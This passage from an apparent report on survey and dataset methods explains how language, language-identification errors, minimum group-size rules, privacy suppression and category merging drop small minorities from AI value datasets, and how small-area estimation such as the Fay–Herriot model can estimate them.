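The language people use can affect how they rate models. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models leaned strongly towards secular and self-expressive values in English, less so in French, Italian and Portuguese, and that some moved towards traditional values in Hindi. Two neighbours in Delhi who type the same request in different languages may therefore choose between quite different replies, so their ratings could differ even if their values are the same. Where a model writes a language badly, a low rating may only reflect poor grammar.

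Many tests avoid these difficulties by leaving languages out. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) covers 13 countries in seven widely spoken languages, testing Kenya in English. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) also uses only English for Nigeria, and acknowledges that it therefore cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of naming the country.

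### Languages with little online text

Language models learn mostly from internet text, and most languages have very little of it. Only 38 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages account for more than 0.1% of web content, according to figures that Kazemi and colleagues cite. They tested whether this shortage makes models worse at representing people's values. For each of 21 country-language pairs, they gave two OpenAI models 94 World Values Survey questions in the language and asked how a citizen of the country would answer. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the real average by at least half of that average.

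Error rates were more than five times as high in the languages with the least text as in those with the most. A language's share of websites accounted for 72% of the variation in GPT-4-turbo's error rate and 44% of the variation in the newer GPT-4o's. The drop suggests that developers can weaken the link. Both models are now well out of date.

There are also reasons to doubt the exact figures. On a ten-point scale, an answer of 6 counts as an error if the true average is 4 but not if it is 8, though it is 2 points off either way. The researchers also left out Mandarin, which has plenty of online text but had an unusually high error rate. Including it would probably have weakened the link between scarce text and errors. Liu and colleagues found other exceptions. DeepSeek-R1 matched opinion in Mongolia and Slovakia surprisingly well, and was not especially close to opinion in China despite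 its good Chinese. A shortage of text in a language is a reasonable warning sign, but it cannot replace testing the model in that language.

### Software that guesses the language

Developers who collect chats or free-text answers on a large scale often run a language identifier, a program that labels each text with a language, and keep only the texts with certain labels. A typical identifier learns from labelled examples how often short sequences of letters occur in each language. For each new text, it then calculates a probability for every language on its list and chooses the most probable one as the label. A text in a language that is not on the list gets a wrong label or none.

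Rare languages cause trouble even when they are on the list, because nearly all the text in a collection is in some other language. The usual measure is the false-positive rate, which *ConLID* (2025) defines as

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

FP is the number of texts that wrongly receive a language's label, and TN is the number of texts in other languages that correctly do not receive it. Suppose an identifier correctly labels 90% of the texts in a language and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows its results for a million messages.

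| Language's true share | Messages in it | Correctly found | Wrongly labelled as it | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 900 | 99% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.02% | 200 | 180 | 1,000 | 15% |

The identifier is equally accurate in every row, but in the last one, five out of six messages labelled as the language are in some other language. A developer who opens that file and finds mostly mislabelled messages has good reason to delete it, which also removes the 180 genuine ones. If nobody opens the file, the dataset appears to have 1,180 messages from speakers of the language, though most are from other people.

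Dialects and mixed writing cause errors of another kind. Neighbouring varieties share most of their letter sequences, and a message that switches between Swahili and English has no single correct label. Identifiers also struggle with casual writing because their training text for most rare languages is largely religious, and a Bible translation contains little that resembles a teenager's chat.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier audits that found errors in automatic language identification, which researchers have called a solved problem since at least 2005. One in 2017 found that identifiers did worse on non-standard English, and another in 2022 found many wrong labels in large multilingual datasets. For the paper's own audit, more than 80 volunteers marked the language of text from ordinary web pages, producing 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties.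 The researchers tested eight popular identifiers on these lines using the F1 score, which runs up to 100 and combines the share of a language's texts that an identifier finds with the share of its labels that are right.

GlotLID, which covers the most languages, scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it supports, and 60.4 when unsupported languages were included. An older program, CLD2, scored higher on the languages it supports (79.3), but it supports only 68 of the 109. On a combined set of test data, the large language model GPT-5 nearly matched GlotLID for 76 widely supported languages (91.8 against 93.5) but fell far behind for African languages (66.6 against 90.6).

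The true picture is probably worse than the test shows, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing identifiers to find pages for the volunteers, so a language that no identifier recognises had little chance of being included. They also removed lines of fewer than ten characters as too short for language identification to make sense, but many survey answers are that short.

Their own cleaning shows that a sensible filter can misidentify genuine text. To remove stray English from the other languages, they ran a standard language identifier over the lines. It mistook so much genuine text for English that they had to exempt Shona, Southern Sotho, Nigerian Pidgin, Irish Gaelic and Scottish Gaelic. In other cases no label is clearly right. Volunteers disagreed about 2,137 of the lines that more than one of them had marked, and over half of these disagreements were about which kind of Arabic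 a line was in.

Language identifiers are improving. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of about 0.002% for a new identifier, a quarter lower than that of the widely used fastText. At 0.002%, the last row of the table would have 20 wrong labels instead of 1,000. The rate comes from a collection without web text, and it is an average over all languages, so some labels will be wrongly applied much more often than others.

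### Why filters exist and what can replace them

Survey makers have good reasons to limit languages. If nobody on the team reads Amharic, nobody can tell a thoughtful Amharic answer from nonsense, or check whether the question made sense. *Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr et al., 2020) describes the procedure survey researchers recommend. Two translators work independently, a reviewer reconciles their versions with them, someone makes the final decisions, and the team tests the questionnaire on members of the target population and documents each step. This costs about the same for a small language as for a large one, but a small language adds far fewer interviews.

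Some of that cost occurs only once per language, because the World Values Survey reuses earlier translations when it repeats a question. A dataset builder can also borrow a translated questionnaire from an existing survey, provided that someone has checked it for errors like the Vietnamese one.

Where a full translation is too expensive, bilingual interviewers can do some of the work. In 2005 and 2006, interviewers for a survey of 8,634 Latinos in the United States greeted people in both English and Spanish and let them choose between the two. A team can also accept written answers in any language, translate them afterwards and keep the original text so that a speaker of the language can correct the translation. This is riskier than using a tested translation of the questionnaire, but better than getting no answer.

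Automatic filters are the easiest to replace, because a survey can ask people which language they are writing in. If the chats already exist, the developer can keep every message and store the guessed language and its probability beside it. A speaker of the rare language in the table's last row could then read all 1,180 messages labeled as that language. At four messages a minute, this would take about five hours and recover the 180 that are actually in the language. The 20 that the identifier missed would still be under other labels.

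### From ten respondents to five

In the invented survey, about 10 members of the 1% group were online and would have answered. If only half of them can take the survey in a language it offers, that leaves 5. If 80% of those 5 agree with the statement, 4 say yes.

A suitable 95% interval for 4 out of 5 runs from 28% to 99%. Even if all five agreed, the interval would start at 48% and still include the 50% found among everyone else. So no set of answers from these five people could show, at the usual standard, that the group agrees more often than everyone else.

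## Setting a minimum group size and counting who it removes

Many analysts include a group only if it has a minimum number of respondents, such as 30 or 100, so someone who is online, understands the questions and answers all of them can still be missing from the results. Analysts set these minimums because a few answers give an unreliable estimate and may reveal what particular people said. Each reason calls for a different kind of rule, but a blank in a table doesn't show which rule removed the group.

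### Unreliable estimates and identifiable people

A reliability rule sets a minimum number of respondents or a maximum width for the uncertainty range. If a group doesn't meet the rule, researchers can interview more of its members.

Reporting results for a small group can also violate privacy, even when the results are reliable. Suppose a company with only three Eurasian employees surveys its staff and reports that all three think abortion is never justifiable. The figure is reliable because it covers the whole group, but every colleague now knows what each of the three thinks. More interviews can't fix this because the company has no other Eurasian employees to interview.

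Privacy rules therefore restrict the publication of small counts. Under the Arkansas Department of Health's *Small Numbers Standards* (2025), staff are to hide counts from 1 to 9, with some exceptions, along with any percentage calculated from them. They may publish a count of zero. If a table also prints the total, a reader can recover a single hidden count by subtraction, so agencies usually hide a second figure as well. In the invented survey, 20 respondents would meet a minimum of ten. But if 16 of them agree with the statement, the rule would require hiding the count of 4 who do not, and a reader could still calculate it if the table printed both the 16 and the total of 20.

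An agency can also alter small counts instead of hiding them. Under the US Census Bureau's *Disclosure Review Board Rules/Requirements* (2004), every count from 1 to 7 in a custom table became a 4, so readers could see that a group existed but not its exact size. More recent methods add small random errors to the figures. On 4 June 2026, an order from the US Department of Commerce restricted the bureau to hiding figures or making them coarser, for instance by rounding or merging. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) notes that the order's stated aim was accuracy. The association, which represents data users, instead expects less usable information about neighbourhoods and rural communities.

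The order has already delayed the American Community Survey, a large continuing household survey, as The Census Project (2026) complained. The one-year results for 2025 came out on 29 October (Census State Data Centers, 2026), and the Census Bureau (2026) now plans to publish the five-year results in January 2027. Makers of value datasets also need such tables for the population counts they use to weight their samples.

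*National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) separates the two reasons by applying the centre's reliability rules only to figures that have already met its confidentiality requirements. Value datasets would benefit from the same separation. Another team could add respondents or combine several years of data to fill a gap left only because of poor reliability, but it should not try to fill one left to protect privacy.

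### Where the minimums come from

The Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) describes 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. To compare countries, the researchers required at least 100 participants from each, and the countries they included had between 101 and 448,125. Rahwan (2018), in *Reporting Summary*, calls the minimum a "rule of thumb" and states that the team made no power calculation to estimate how many participants the study needed.

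Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reports that 130 countries passed. The rule therefore removed 103 countries and territories, or 44% of the total. Since each had at most 99 participants, together they contributed at most about 10,200 of the 2.3 million participants, or less than half a percent.

Studies of annotators sometimes use a percentage instead. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) examined how 725 people labelled tweets as sexist or not. Following earlier studies, they excluded traits shared by fewer than 2% of the annotators. This removed 69 people, nearly one in ten, including all three who described their ethnicity as Middle Eastern. The researchers also merged 45 countries into five regions, which reduced the number of demographic combinations from 266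 to 117. Dropping the rare traits and most combinations with a single annotator left 56. They found that demographic traits explained about 8% of the variation in labels, but this estimate excludes the people with the rarest backgrounds, whom they had already removed.

A percentage rule is also hard to defend as a way to ensure reliability. A 2% minimum means 15 people in a dataset with 725 annotators, but 20,000 in a survey of a million. A group that made up 1% of that survey would still be removed, even with 10,000 respondents.

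Official statistics often combine several minimums. The Census Bureau (2026) publishes one-year results from the American Community Survey for areas with at least 65,000 residents, and a smaller set of results for areas with at least 20,000. The bureau says that its 2011–2015 tables on detailed ethnic and tribal groups generally included only groups with at least 7,000 members nationwide, or 100 for American Indian and Alaska Native groups. A group also needed at least 50 members in the sample for each area shown, so a tribe with only 100 members would have needed half of them in the survey.

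### Singapore: 95% of the people, a quarter of the groups

*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can answer value questions as members of particular groups would. It takes the correct answers from the World Values Survey's 2,012 respondents in Singapore, grouped by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and by pairs of these traits. "To ensure statistical robustness", it uses a group's answer to a question only if at least 30 members answered it.

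Crossing ethnicity with religion produces 33 groups with at least one respondent. Eight of them pass:

| Group | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Buddhist | 517 | Kept |
| Chinese, no religion | 451 | Kept |
| Chinese Protestant | 328 | Kept |
| Malay Muslim | 227 | Kept |
| Chinese, other religion | 149 | Kept |
| Indian Hindu | 109 | Kept |
| Chinese Roman Catholic | 95 | Kept |
| Indian Muslim | 36 | Kept |
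| Indian Protestant | 15 | Dropped |
| Indian Roman Catholic | 14 | Dropped |
| Indian, no religion | 10 | Dropped |
| Chinese Muslim | 8 | Dropped |
| 21 other groups together | 53 | Dropped |

The rule kept 8 of the 33 groups, or 24%. Those eight groups have 1,912 members, so Tan and colleagues correctly report that they cover 95.0% of people.

The 100 people it removed were also far from a cross-section of Singapore. Subtracting the kept groups from each ethnicity's total shows where they came from:

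| Ethnicity | Respondents | Kept | Dropped | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1,549 | 1,540 | 9 | 0.6% |
| Malay | 236 | 227 | 9 | 3.8% |
| Indian (South Asian) | 190 | 145 | 45 | 23.7% |
| Others | 21 | 0 | 21 | 100% |
| Eurasian | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Caucasian | 6 | 0 | 6 | 100% |

Indian respondents were about 40 times as likely to be dropped as Chinese respondents. All ten Eurasian respondents were dropped whatever their religion, because even together they were too few to meet the minimum group size. Crossing age with religion removed more people (276) and lowered coverage to 86.3%.

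A group that meets the minimum size can still have too few valid answers to some questions, because people skip questions or answer "don't know". One of the smallest groups defined by age and religion had enough valid answers for only 179 of the 214 questions. Groups whose members hesitate to answer sensitive questions may therefore be missing from the data on those questions.

The models also weren't tested on the dropped groups. Before any training on the survey, seven open models picked the most common answer among Chinese people aged 16 to 24 in 49% of cases, but the most common answer among Malays aged 35 to 44 in only 38%. Their accuracy for Eurasians or Chinese Muslims is unknown.

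Tan and colleagues checked whether small groups gave less reliable results. For each group and question, they measured the most popular answer's lead over the runner-up, and found that this lead had no relation to group size. But the same lead is less reliable in a smaller group. A lead of 10 percentage points is 3 people in a group of 30 and about 155 among the Chinese respondents. In the group of 30, the lead would reverse if two people switched from the top answer to the runner-up. This difference in reliability is largely why it makes sense to require at least 30 respondents.

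### The chance of reaching thirty

Whether a group passes depends partly on luck. In a random sample of 2,000, the chance that a group with population share p has at least 30 respondents is

P(30 or more) = 1 − Σ C(2000, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 29

Here C(2000, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 2,000. The sum adds the chances of having each number of respondents from 0 to 29.

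| Share of population | Expected respondents | Chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | Less than one in a million |
| 1% | 20 | 2% |
| 1.25% | 25 | 18% |
| 1.5% | 30 | 52% |
| 2% | 40 | 96% |

The 1% group in the invented survey would therefore fail about 49 times out of 50. A group must make up almost 2% of the population to have a 95% chance of passing. Anyone who chooses a sample of 2,000 and a minimum of 30 effectively excludes groups much smaller than 2%, perhaps without noticing.

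A group that makes up 1% of the population would have a 95% chance of meeting a minimum of 30 respondents in a survey of just under 4,000 people. A minimum of 50 would require about 6,200 people, and the Moral Machine's minimum of 100 would require about 11,700. These figures assume that every member of the group can take part. If internet access and language reduce the group's share to 5 respondents in 2,000, even a minimum of 30 requires a survey of nearly 16,000.

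Combining traits makes the problem much worse, because the number of cells multiplies. Singapore's data distinguish 6 ethnicities, 8 answers on religion, 6 age groups and 2 sexes:

| Traits combined | Cells | Average respondents per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 6 | 335 |
| Ethnicity and religion | 48 | 42 |
| Ethnicity, religion and age | 288 | 7 |
| Ethnicity, religion, age and sex | 576 | 3.5 |

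Tan and colleagues grouped respondents by only two traits, ethnicity and religion. Adding age and sex would have split each group into 12 cells. Even if members were spread evenly across those cells, only Chinese Buddhists and Chinese people without a religion would average 30 or more per cell. These two groups make up 48% of the sample, and the cutoff would remove everyone else, including every Malay, Indian and Christian respondent. Analyzing young Malay women, or any other group defined by several traits, requires either a far larger survey or a different method.

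### One respondent short

Precision changes only gradually around a minimum group size of 30. If half of a group agrees with a statement, the 95% margin of error is ±18.2 percentage points with 29 respondents and ±17.9 with 30. The cutoff therefore excludes a group of 29 even though one more respondent would narrow the margin by only 0.3 points.

In Singapore, the survey reached 15 Indian Protestants and 14 Indian Catholics. Merging them into a group of Indian Christians would give 29 people, one short of the minimum of 30. Malays aged 16 to 24 and those aged 65 or over also fell short. The sample had 236 Malays, of whom 180 were in the four age groups that met the minimum. That leaves 56 for the other two, and since neither reached 30, each must have had between 27 and 29 members. All six Chinese age groups met the minimum, so the results show how values differ between young and old Chinese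 Singaporeans but not between young and old Malays.

### Merging people into "Other"

An analyst can merge small groups until they meet the minimum size instead of dropping them. The 149 Chinese respondents in the category for other religions were kept this way. They presumably include many Taoists, because the list of religions has no entry for Taoism, but there is no way to confirm this from the category. Tan and colleagues then had models answer as a typical member of this category.

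Merging can also hide how a small group differs from others. In the invented survey, 16 of the group's 20 members agree with the statement. Suppose an analyst merges them with another group of 20, of whom 4 agree. The merged group has 40 members, which meets the minimum size, and 50% of them agree, the same as everyone else. A reader would conclude that minorities think like the majority, although both original groups differ from it by 30 percentage points.

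Broad categories have enough respondents to need no minimum size, but they can also hide small groups. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the World Values Survey for ten groups, each defined by a single trait. One group covers all the available Latin American countries, another covers the Middle East, and "old people" means anyone born in or before 1980. A model could match the Middle East as a whole while misrepresenting its Christians, who are not a separate group. The researchers left out an eleventh group, teenagers, because the survey has no data on them.

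### American Indians and Alaska Natives

Hiding and merging have both affected American Indians and Alaska Natives in US statistics. The National Center for Health Statistics says it replaces unreliable percentages in its annual report with an asterisk. Native people see that asterisk so often that *Data Disaggregation*, from the National Congress of American Indians, uses the term "Asterisk Nation". It attributes the asterisks to small samples and large margins of error, but also to agencies that leave Native people out when they collect data.

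Merging racial categories makes samples of Native people even smaller. Native News Online's *New report urges federal government to rethink how it collects data* reports that more than half of Native people identified with more than one race in the 2020 census. Many agencies and researchers put all multiracial people into a category called "two or more races". The researcher Robert Maxim told Marketplace's *Why federal government data under represent Native Americans* (2023) that on government surveys this may exclude about 70% of Native people and leave "a really artificially small sample". He says this is why measures such as the monthly jobs report leave out Native workers.

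This happened to Maxim himself, a citizen of the Mashpee Wampanoag tribe in Massachusetts who works at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. He told Marketplace (2024) that a superior once asked whether he had forgotten to fill in the staff survey, because it showed no Native employees. Maxim had ticked both "American Indian/Alaska Native" and "white", so the survey had counted him under "two or more races".

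Ethnicity categories can remove people in the same way. Nearly a third of Native Americans are Latino, according to Brookings' *Why the federal government needs to change how it collects data*, and many datasets count them only as Latino. Bennett-Begaye reports in *Indigenous identity invisible within the data* that the public health researcher Abigail Echo-Hawk has taught her two sons, who are also Mexican, never to tick "Hispanic" on a form. People who know how the categories work can stay in the Native American count this way, but only by giving an incomplete answer.

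Changing who counts as a member can bring a group above the minimum size. Tribal Business News cites an estimate that as many as 5% of US undergraduates identify as Native in combination with another race or ethnicity, five times as many as identify only as Native. By that estimate, a random sample of 2,000 undergraduates would include about 20 students who are only Native, too few for a minimum of 30, and about 100 who are Native and another race or ethnicity. If the analyst counts everyone who identifies as Native, the group has about 120 students and meets the minimum without any more interviews.

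New federal standards combine the questions on race and ethnicity into one. Brookings considers them a possible solution for universities. An opinion piece in The Hill predicts that even more people will be counted as "two or more races" and calls for a separate question on Indigenous identity, as in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A single question can work if agencies count people under every box they tick.

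A minimum group size can be applied incorrectly. The Census Bureau normally publishes its detailed tribal tables only every five years (Census Bureau, 2023). In the June 2023 edition, it accidentally applied stricter minimums than intended and hid some results that should have been public. It later published them, according to its *Release of Additional 2017-2021 ACS 5-Year Selected Population Tables*. Until then, a tribe whose figures were missing could not have known whether they had been withheld under the intended rule or by mistake.

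### Choosing mergers with the people concerned

Some merging is unavoidable, and official agencies do it routinely, so the important question is who decides which groups belong together. When a detailed table fails the release rules, for example, the Census Bureau may still publish a version with fewer categories, as Social Explorer's *American Community Survey data suppression* describes.

An analyst could merge the eight Chinese Muslims in Singapore with the Malay Muslims or with the other Chinese. The first seems more sensible for questions about prayer, and the second might be better for questions about family customs. The analyst can only guess, but members of the group could probably say which merger fits, and consulting them would cost little compared with the survey. This should happen before anyone looks at the survey answers, so that the analyst can't choose the merger that gives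 the most convenient result. The dataset should also keep the original categories, as PRISM keeps its participants' own descriptions.

Combining several years of data avoids having to choose between groups. Two rounds of the invented survey would include about 40 members of the 1% group, giving it a 96% chance of meeting the minimum size. But opinions change between rounds, especially on a subject as new as AI.

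### Judging an estimate by its width

The standards that Parker and colleagues describe use the number 30 only as a first test. A percentage needs at least 30 respondents and also an effective sample size of at least 30. (In a survey whose weights halve the effective size, a group would need about 60 people.) The analyst then calculates a 95% interval with the Clopper–Pearson method, a cautious formula that contains the true value at least 95% of the time in simple random samples, and looks at its width:

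- If the interval is at most 5 points wide, the percentage can normally appear.
- If it is 30 points wide or more, the centre withholds the percentage.
- In between, the percentage can normally appear unless the interval is wider than 130% of the percentage itself.

The last condition concerns rare answers. In one of the centre's examples, about 2.0% of 447 Black children had high blood pressure, with an interval from 0.3% to 6.4%. The estimate fails despite the hundreds of children because the interval is about three times as wide as the estimate itself. The estimate that 98% did not have high blood pressure passes, although it contains the same information. The centre would publish the 98% figure with a footnote that the 2% figure may be unreliable.

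These rules are stricter than a simple minimum of 30. If 15 out of 30 people agree, the interval runs from 31% to 69%, which is too wide. An evenly divided group needs nearly 50 respondents to pass. With 24 out of 30, the interval is 31 points wide and just fails, while 27 out of 30 passes. Many of the answers that the Singapore study accepted from its smallest groups would therefore have failed the US standard. In the invented survey, the group where 16 out of 20 agree is below the minimum size, and its interval, from 56% to 94%, is also too wide. With 4 out of 5, the interval is 71 points wide.

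Width makes more sense than headcount because it measures what the analyst cares about, but on its own it would favour groups whose members agree with each other. If all 20 members of a group say yes, the interval runs from 83% to 100%, a width of 17 points, compared with 32 points for an evenly divided group of 40. A rule based only on width would publish the first group and hide the second, making small groups look unusually united.

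The Census Bureau has also used precision to decide what to release. It compared the standard error of each estimate with the estimate itself, and withheld a whole table if too many of its estimates were imprecise. Users complained that this was too conservative, and the Bureau looked for alternatives in *An Investigation of Data Release Rules for Medians and Zero Estimates*.

### What readers use when a figure is missing

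A minimum group size helps keep readers from mistaking chance agreement in a small sample for real consensus. Suppose that 25 groups have eight respondents each, and that the population behind each group is evenly divided on a statement. There is an 84% chance that at least one group will appear nearly unanimous, with seven or eight respondents on the same side. A journalist looking for a striking result could report that one. Printing uncertainty intervals would help careful readers, but headlines seldom include them, and a developer's software may read only the percentage.

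Parker and colleagues also note that large reports need an automatic rule because they contain too many figures for anyone to examine individually. In shorter reports, the centre lets analysts publish an estimate that fails the rule if they justify it and add a footnote. A value dataset with a few dozen groups could do the same, at least where privacy is not at stake.

Withholding a figure can also mislead, however, because people who need one will probably use the total instead. For the invented group, the total is off by 30 points. An estimate from 20 members would typically be off by about 9 points and one from 5 members by about 18, so even the estimate from 5 would usually be closer than the total.

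The total would be the better estimate if the group thought like everyone else, because it would be almost exactly right, while the estimate from five members would typically miss by 22 points. As a rough guide, a group's own answers are the better choice when the group differs from the total by more than the standard error of those answers, which is around 10 points with 20 respondents and 20 points with 5. The analyst doesn't know how much any single group differs from the total, but can use all the groups together to estimate how much they tend to differ, and then decide how much weight to give a small group's own answers.

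## Estimating small groups by borrowing from similar ones

Small-area estimation uses a formula to weigh a group against the others in this way. Statisticians first developed it for places such as counties, but *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data* (Wu and Stephenson, 2023) counts any place or demographic group with few or no respondents as a "small area", so a religious minority can be one too.

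### The direct estimate, the prediction and the compromise

The analyst starts with two estimates for each group. The first, called the direct estimate, uses only the group's own respondents. In the invented survey, 16 of the group's 20 respondents agree with the statement, so the direct estimate is 80%. Direct estimates are right on average, but this one has a standard error of 9 points.

The other estimate is a prediction from a regression, an equation that relates the answers of all the groups to things the analyst knows about them. Suppose the survey has 40 groups, and agreement tends to be 70% in groups with an average age of 30 and to fall by 1 percentage point for each additional year. The regression then predicts 50% agreement for a group with an average age of 50. Because it uses all 40 groups, its predictions are much steadier than an estimate from 20 people's answers. But it misses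 anything that sets a group apart from others of the same average age.

The usual way to combine the two comes from Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the US Census Bureau, who published it in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. Their model has two parts:

direct estimate = true value + sampling error

true value = prediction + group effect

The sampling error comes from the luck of who ends up in the sample. The group effect is whatever the regression misses about the group. The final estimate is a compromise:

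estimate = w × direct estimate + (1 − w) × prediction

w = between-group variance / (between-group variance + sampling variance)

The between-group variance measures how far the groups' true values tend to lie from their predictions, and the sampling variance is the square of the standard error. When the true values are usually close to the predictions, w is close to 0 and the estimate is mostly the prediction. As a group's number of respondents grows, w approaches 1 and the estimate depends mostly on the group's own answers.

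For the invented group, suppose the prediction is 50% and the standard deviation between groups is 6 points, which makes the between-group variance 36. With 20 respondents, 80% of whom agree, the sampling variance is 80 × 20 / 20 = 80. The weight on the group's own result is 36 / 116, or about 0.31, and the estimate is 0.31 × 80% + 0.69 × 50% = 59%. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, always with 80% of respondents agreeing.

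| Respondents | Standard error | Weight on own answers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.9 points | 0.10 | 53% |
| 20 | 8.9 points | 0.31 | 59% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 0.69 | 71% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 0.92 | 78% |

There is no sudden cutoff, since going from 29 respondents to 30 moves the estimate by only about 0.2 points.

### Where the two variances come from

The analyst calculates the sampling variance from the survey data, using the standard error formula and an allowance for weighting. The between-group variance is harder to estimate because nobody observes the groups' true values, so the analyst uses the gaps between the direct estimates and the predictions. If the squared gaps average 116 and sampling error accounts for 80 of that, the remaining 36 must come from real differences between groups.

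This subtraction is unreliable when there are only a few groups. It can give a negative number, which software usually replaces with zero. Every group's estimate then equals its prediction, whatever its members said.

The sampling variance can also be misleading in very small groups. If all five members of a group agree, the formula gives a variance of zero, so the group's own answers get a weight of 1 and the estimate is 100%. If one of the five had disagreed, the estimate would be 53%. Wu, Lindgren and Hanson (2026), in *Areal Disaggregation*, warn that the Fay–Herriot model needs stable direct estimates and variances, and can perform poorly when data are very sparse. One fix is to calculate the variance from the prediction instead of the group's own answers. With a prediction of 50%, five unanimous respondents then get a weight of 0.07 and an estimate of 53%.

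### Most groups gain, but an unusual group can lose

If the model's assumptions hold, the compromise is typically more accurate than either the direct estimate or the prediction. With 20 respondents per group and the variances used above, the direct estimate is typically off by 8.9 points, the prediction by 6.0 and the compromise by 5.0. With 5 respondents per group, the errors are 17.9, 6.0 and 5.7. The compromise is slightly wrong about nearly every group, but it avoids the extreme estimates that small samples produce.

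These are averages over many groups, and the invented group is unusual. Its true agreement is 80%, and the 30-point gap between that and its prediction is five times the standard deviation between groups. With 20 respondents, the compromise will average 59%, which is 21 points too low, while an estimate from the group's own answers would typically miss by 9 points. With 5 respondents, the compromise is still worse, missing by 27 points compared with 18.

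One can work out which groups benefit. A group can expect a smaller squared error from the compromise than from its own answers only if its true value lies within this distance of the prediction:

√(2 × between-group variance + sampling variance)

That is about 12 points with 20 respondents and 20 points with 5. If the group effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6, about 96% of groups with 20 respondents lie close enough. This is an excellent trade-off for a national statistics office. Makers of a value dataset may see it differently, because the other 4% are the groups whose values are hardest to guess, and a developer could guess the values of the 96% fairly well without surveying them.

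An analyst may not be able to tell from the data that a group belongs to the 4%. Even if the model were correct, about 2% of groups with 20 respondents and a prediction of 50% would have a result at least 30 points from the prediction. Among 40 such groups, the chance of at least one result that extreme is roughly even. An analyst who sees 80% can't tell whether the group is different or the result is due to chance.

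Two changes would help the invented group. If groups really differed more, with a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 6, the weight would rise to 0.74 and the estimate to 72%. A better regression would help about as much. If religious attendance explained much of the disagreement over the statement and the group attended often, a regression that included attendance might predict 70%, and the estimate would then be 73% with the original weight. Analysts who want to represent unusual groups should therefore look hard for traits that explain why those groups are unusual, and ask about those traits in the survey.

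### Models of individual answers

The Fay–Herriot model works with one percentage per group. A unit-level model uses each respondent's answer. George Battese, Rachel Harter and Wayne Fuller published the classic version in 1988, when they combined farm surveys with satellite images to estimate how much corn and soybean each of a dozen Iowa counties was growing. For a yes-or-no question, a modern version looks like this:

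log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + effects of the person's traits + group effect

Here p is the chance that a person agrees. The logarithm keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. The analyst fits the equation to the respondents' answers, uses it to predict how everyone in the group would answer, and averages the predictions. As in the Fay–Herriot model, the fewer respondents a group has, the closer its group effect stays to zero.

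Working with individuals lets the model correct for an unrepresentative sample. If the 20 respondents are younger than the group as a whole, and young people agree more often, the model can adjust for that. It also doesn't need a separate variance for each group, so it can still handle a group whose five respondents all agree. But the analyst must know the make-up of the whole group, such as how many members are over 65, and a census may not provide that for a small religious or linguistic minority.

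Unit-level models also tend to ignore survey weights. Wu and colleagues point out that this biases the results if, for example, a survey deliberately oversampled city dwellers and they answer differently from people in the countryside. They suggest including urban or rural residence in the model, then weighting the urban and rural estimates by their true shares of the population.

When a group has no respondents, the estimate rests entirely on the model's prediction. For the invented group, the model's estimate would be 50%, with a 95% range of about 38% to 62%, which doesn't contain the true 80%. The survey would have no answers from members that could reveal the error. An analyst could produce a figure for South Korea's Jeju Island in the same way, from mainlanders' answers and the islanders' ages and education.

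Borrowing can even produce separate estimates for groups that a survey's publisher has merged. Kenya released its 2021 time-use survey by county, and Wu and colleagues estimated unpaid care and domestic work in the smaller districts using information about each district and the tendency of neighbouring districts to resemble each other. They acknowledge that the county figures alone cannot determine the district figures. Similarly, a figure for "other religion" alone cannot determine the figure for Taoists, and an analyst trying to estimate it would also have no map to show which religious groups are likely to be similar.

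The conclusions from each of these models hold only if the model is right, which is difficult to verify. Wu and Stephenson describe this weakness.

### Deciding where Americans get ballots in their own language

A government can nevertheless rest legal rights on such estimates. Under Section 203 of the US Voting Rights Act, some places must provide election materials in languages other than English. The director of the Census Bureau determines which places these are by comparing estimates with fixed thresholds. Slud, Franco and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Methodology (2021) for Voting Rights Act, Section 203 Determinations*, set out the rules. A county, or in some states a smaller unit such as a town, must help a language group if it meets both of these conditions:

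- The group's voting-age citizens with limited English number more than 10,000, or make up more than 5% of all voting-age citizens in the place.
- The illiteracy rate among them is higher than the rate for voting-age citizens nationally, which was 1.31% in the 2021 round.

In the Census Bureau's *Section 203 Language Determinations*, illiteracy means having less than a fifth-grade education. For a whole state, only the 5% threshold applies. American Indian areas and Alaska Native regions have their own version, which compares the group with the area's American Indian and Alaska Native citizens. If a group passes it, every county or town that contains any part of the area must provide the materials.

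The law covers only Spanish and the languages of Asian, American Indian and Alaska Native groups, so Russian speakers cannot qualify no matter how many live in a county. The 73 covered language groups and nearly 8,000 counties and towns still make more than half a million possible combinations.

The Bureau uses five years of data from the American Community Survey. The survey is very large, but Slud and colleagues report that some combinations have thousands of respondents and others have only one. The standard errors of the direct estimates are often large compared with the estimates, and in such small samples the standard errors are also unreliable.

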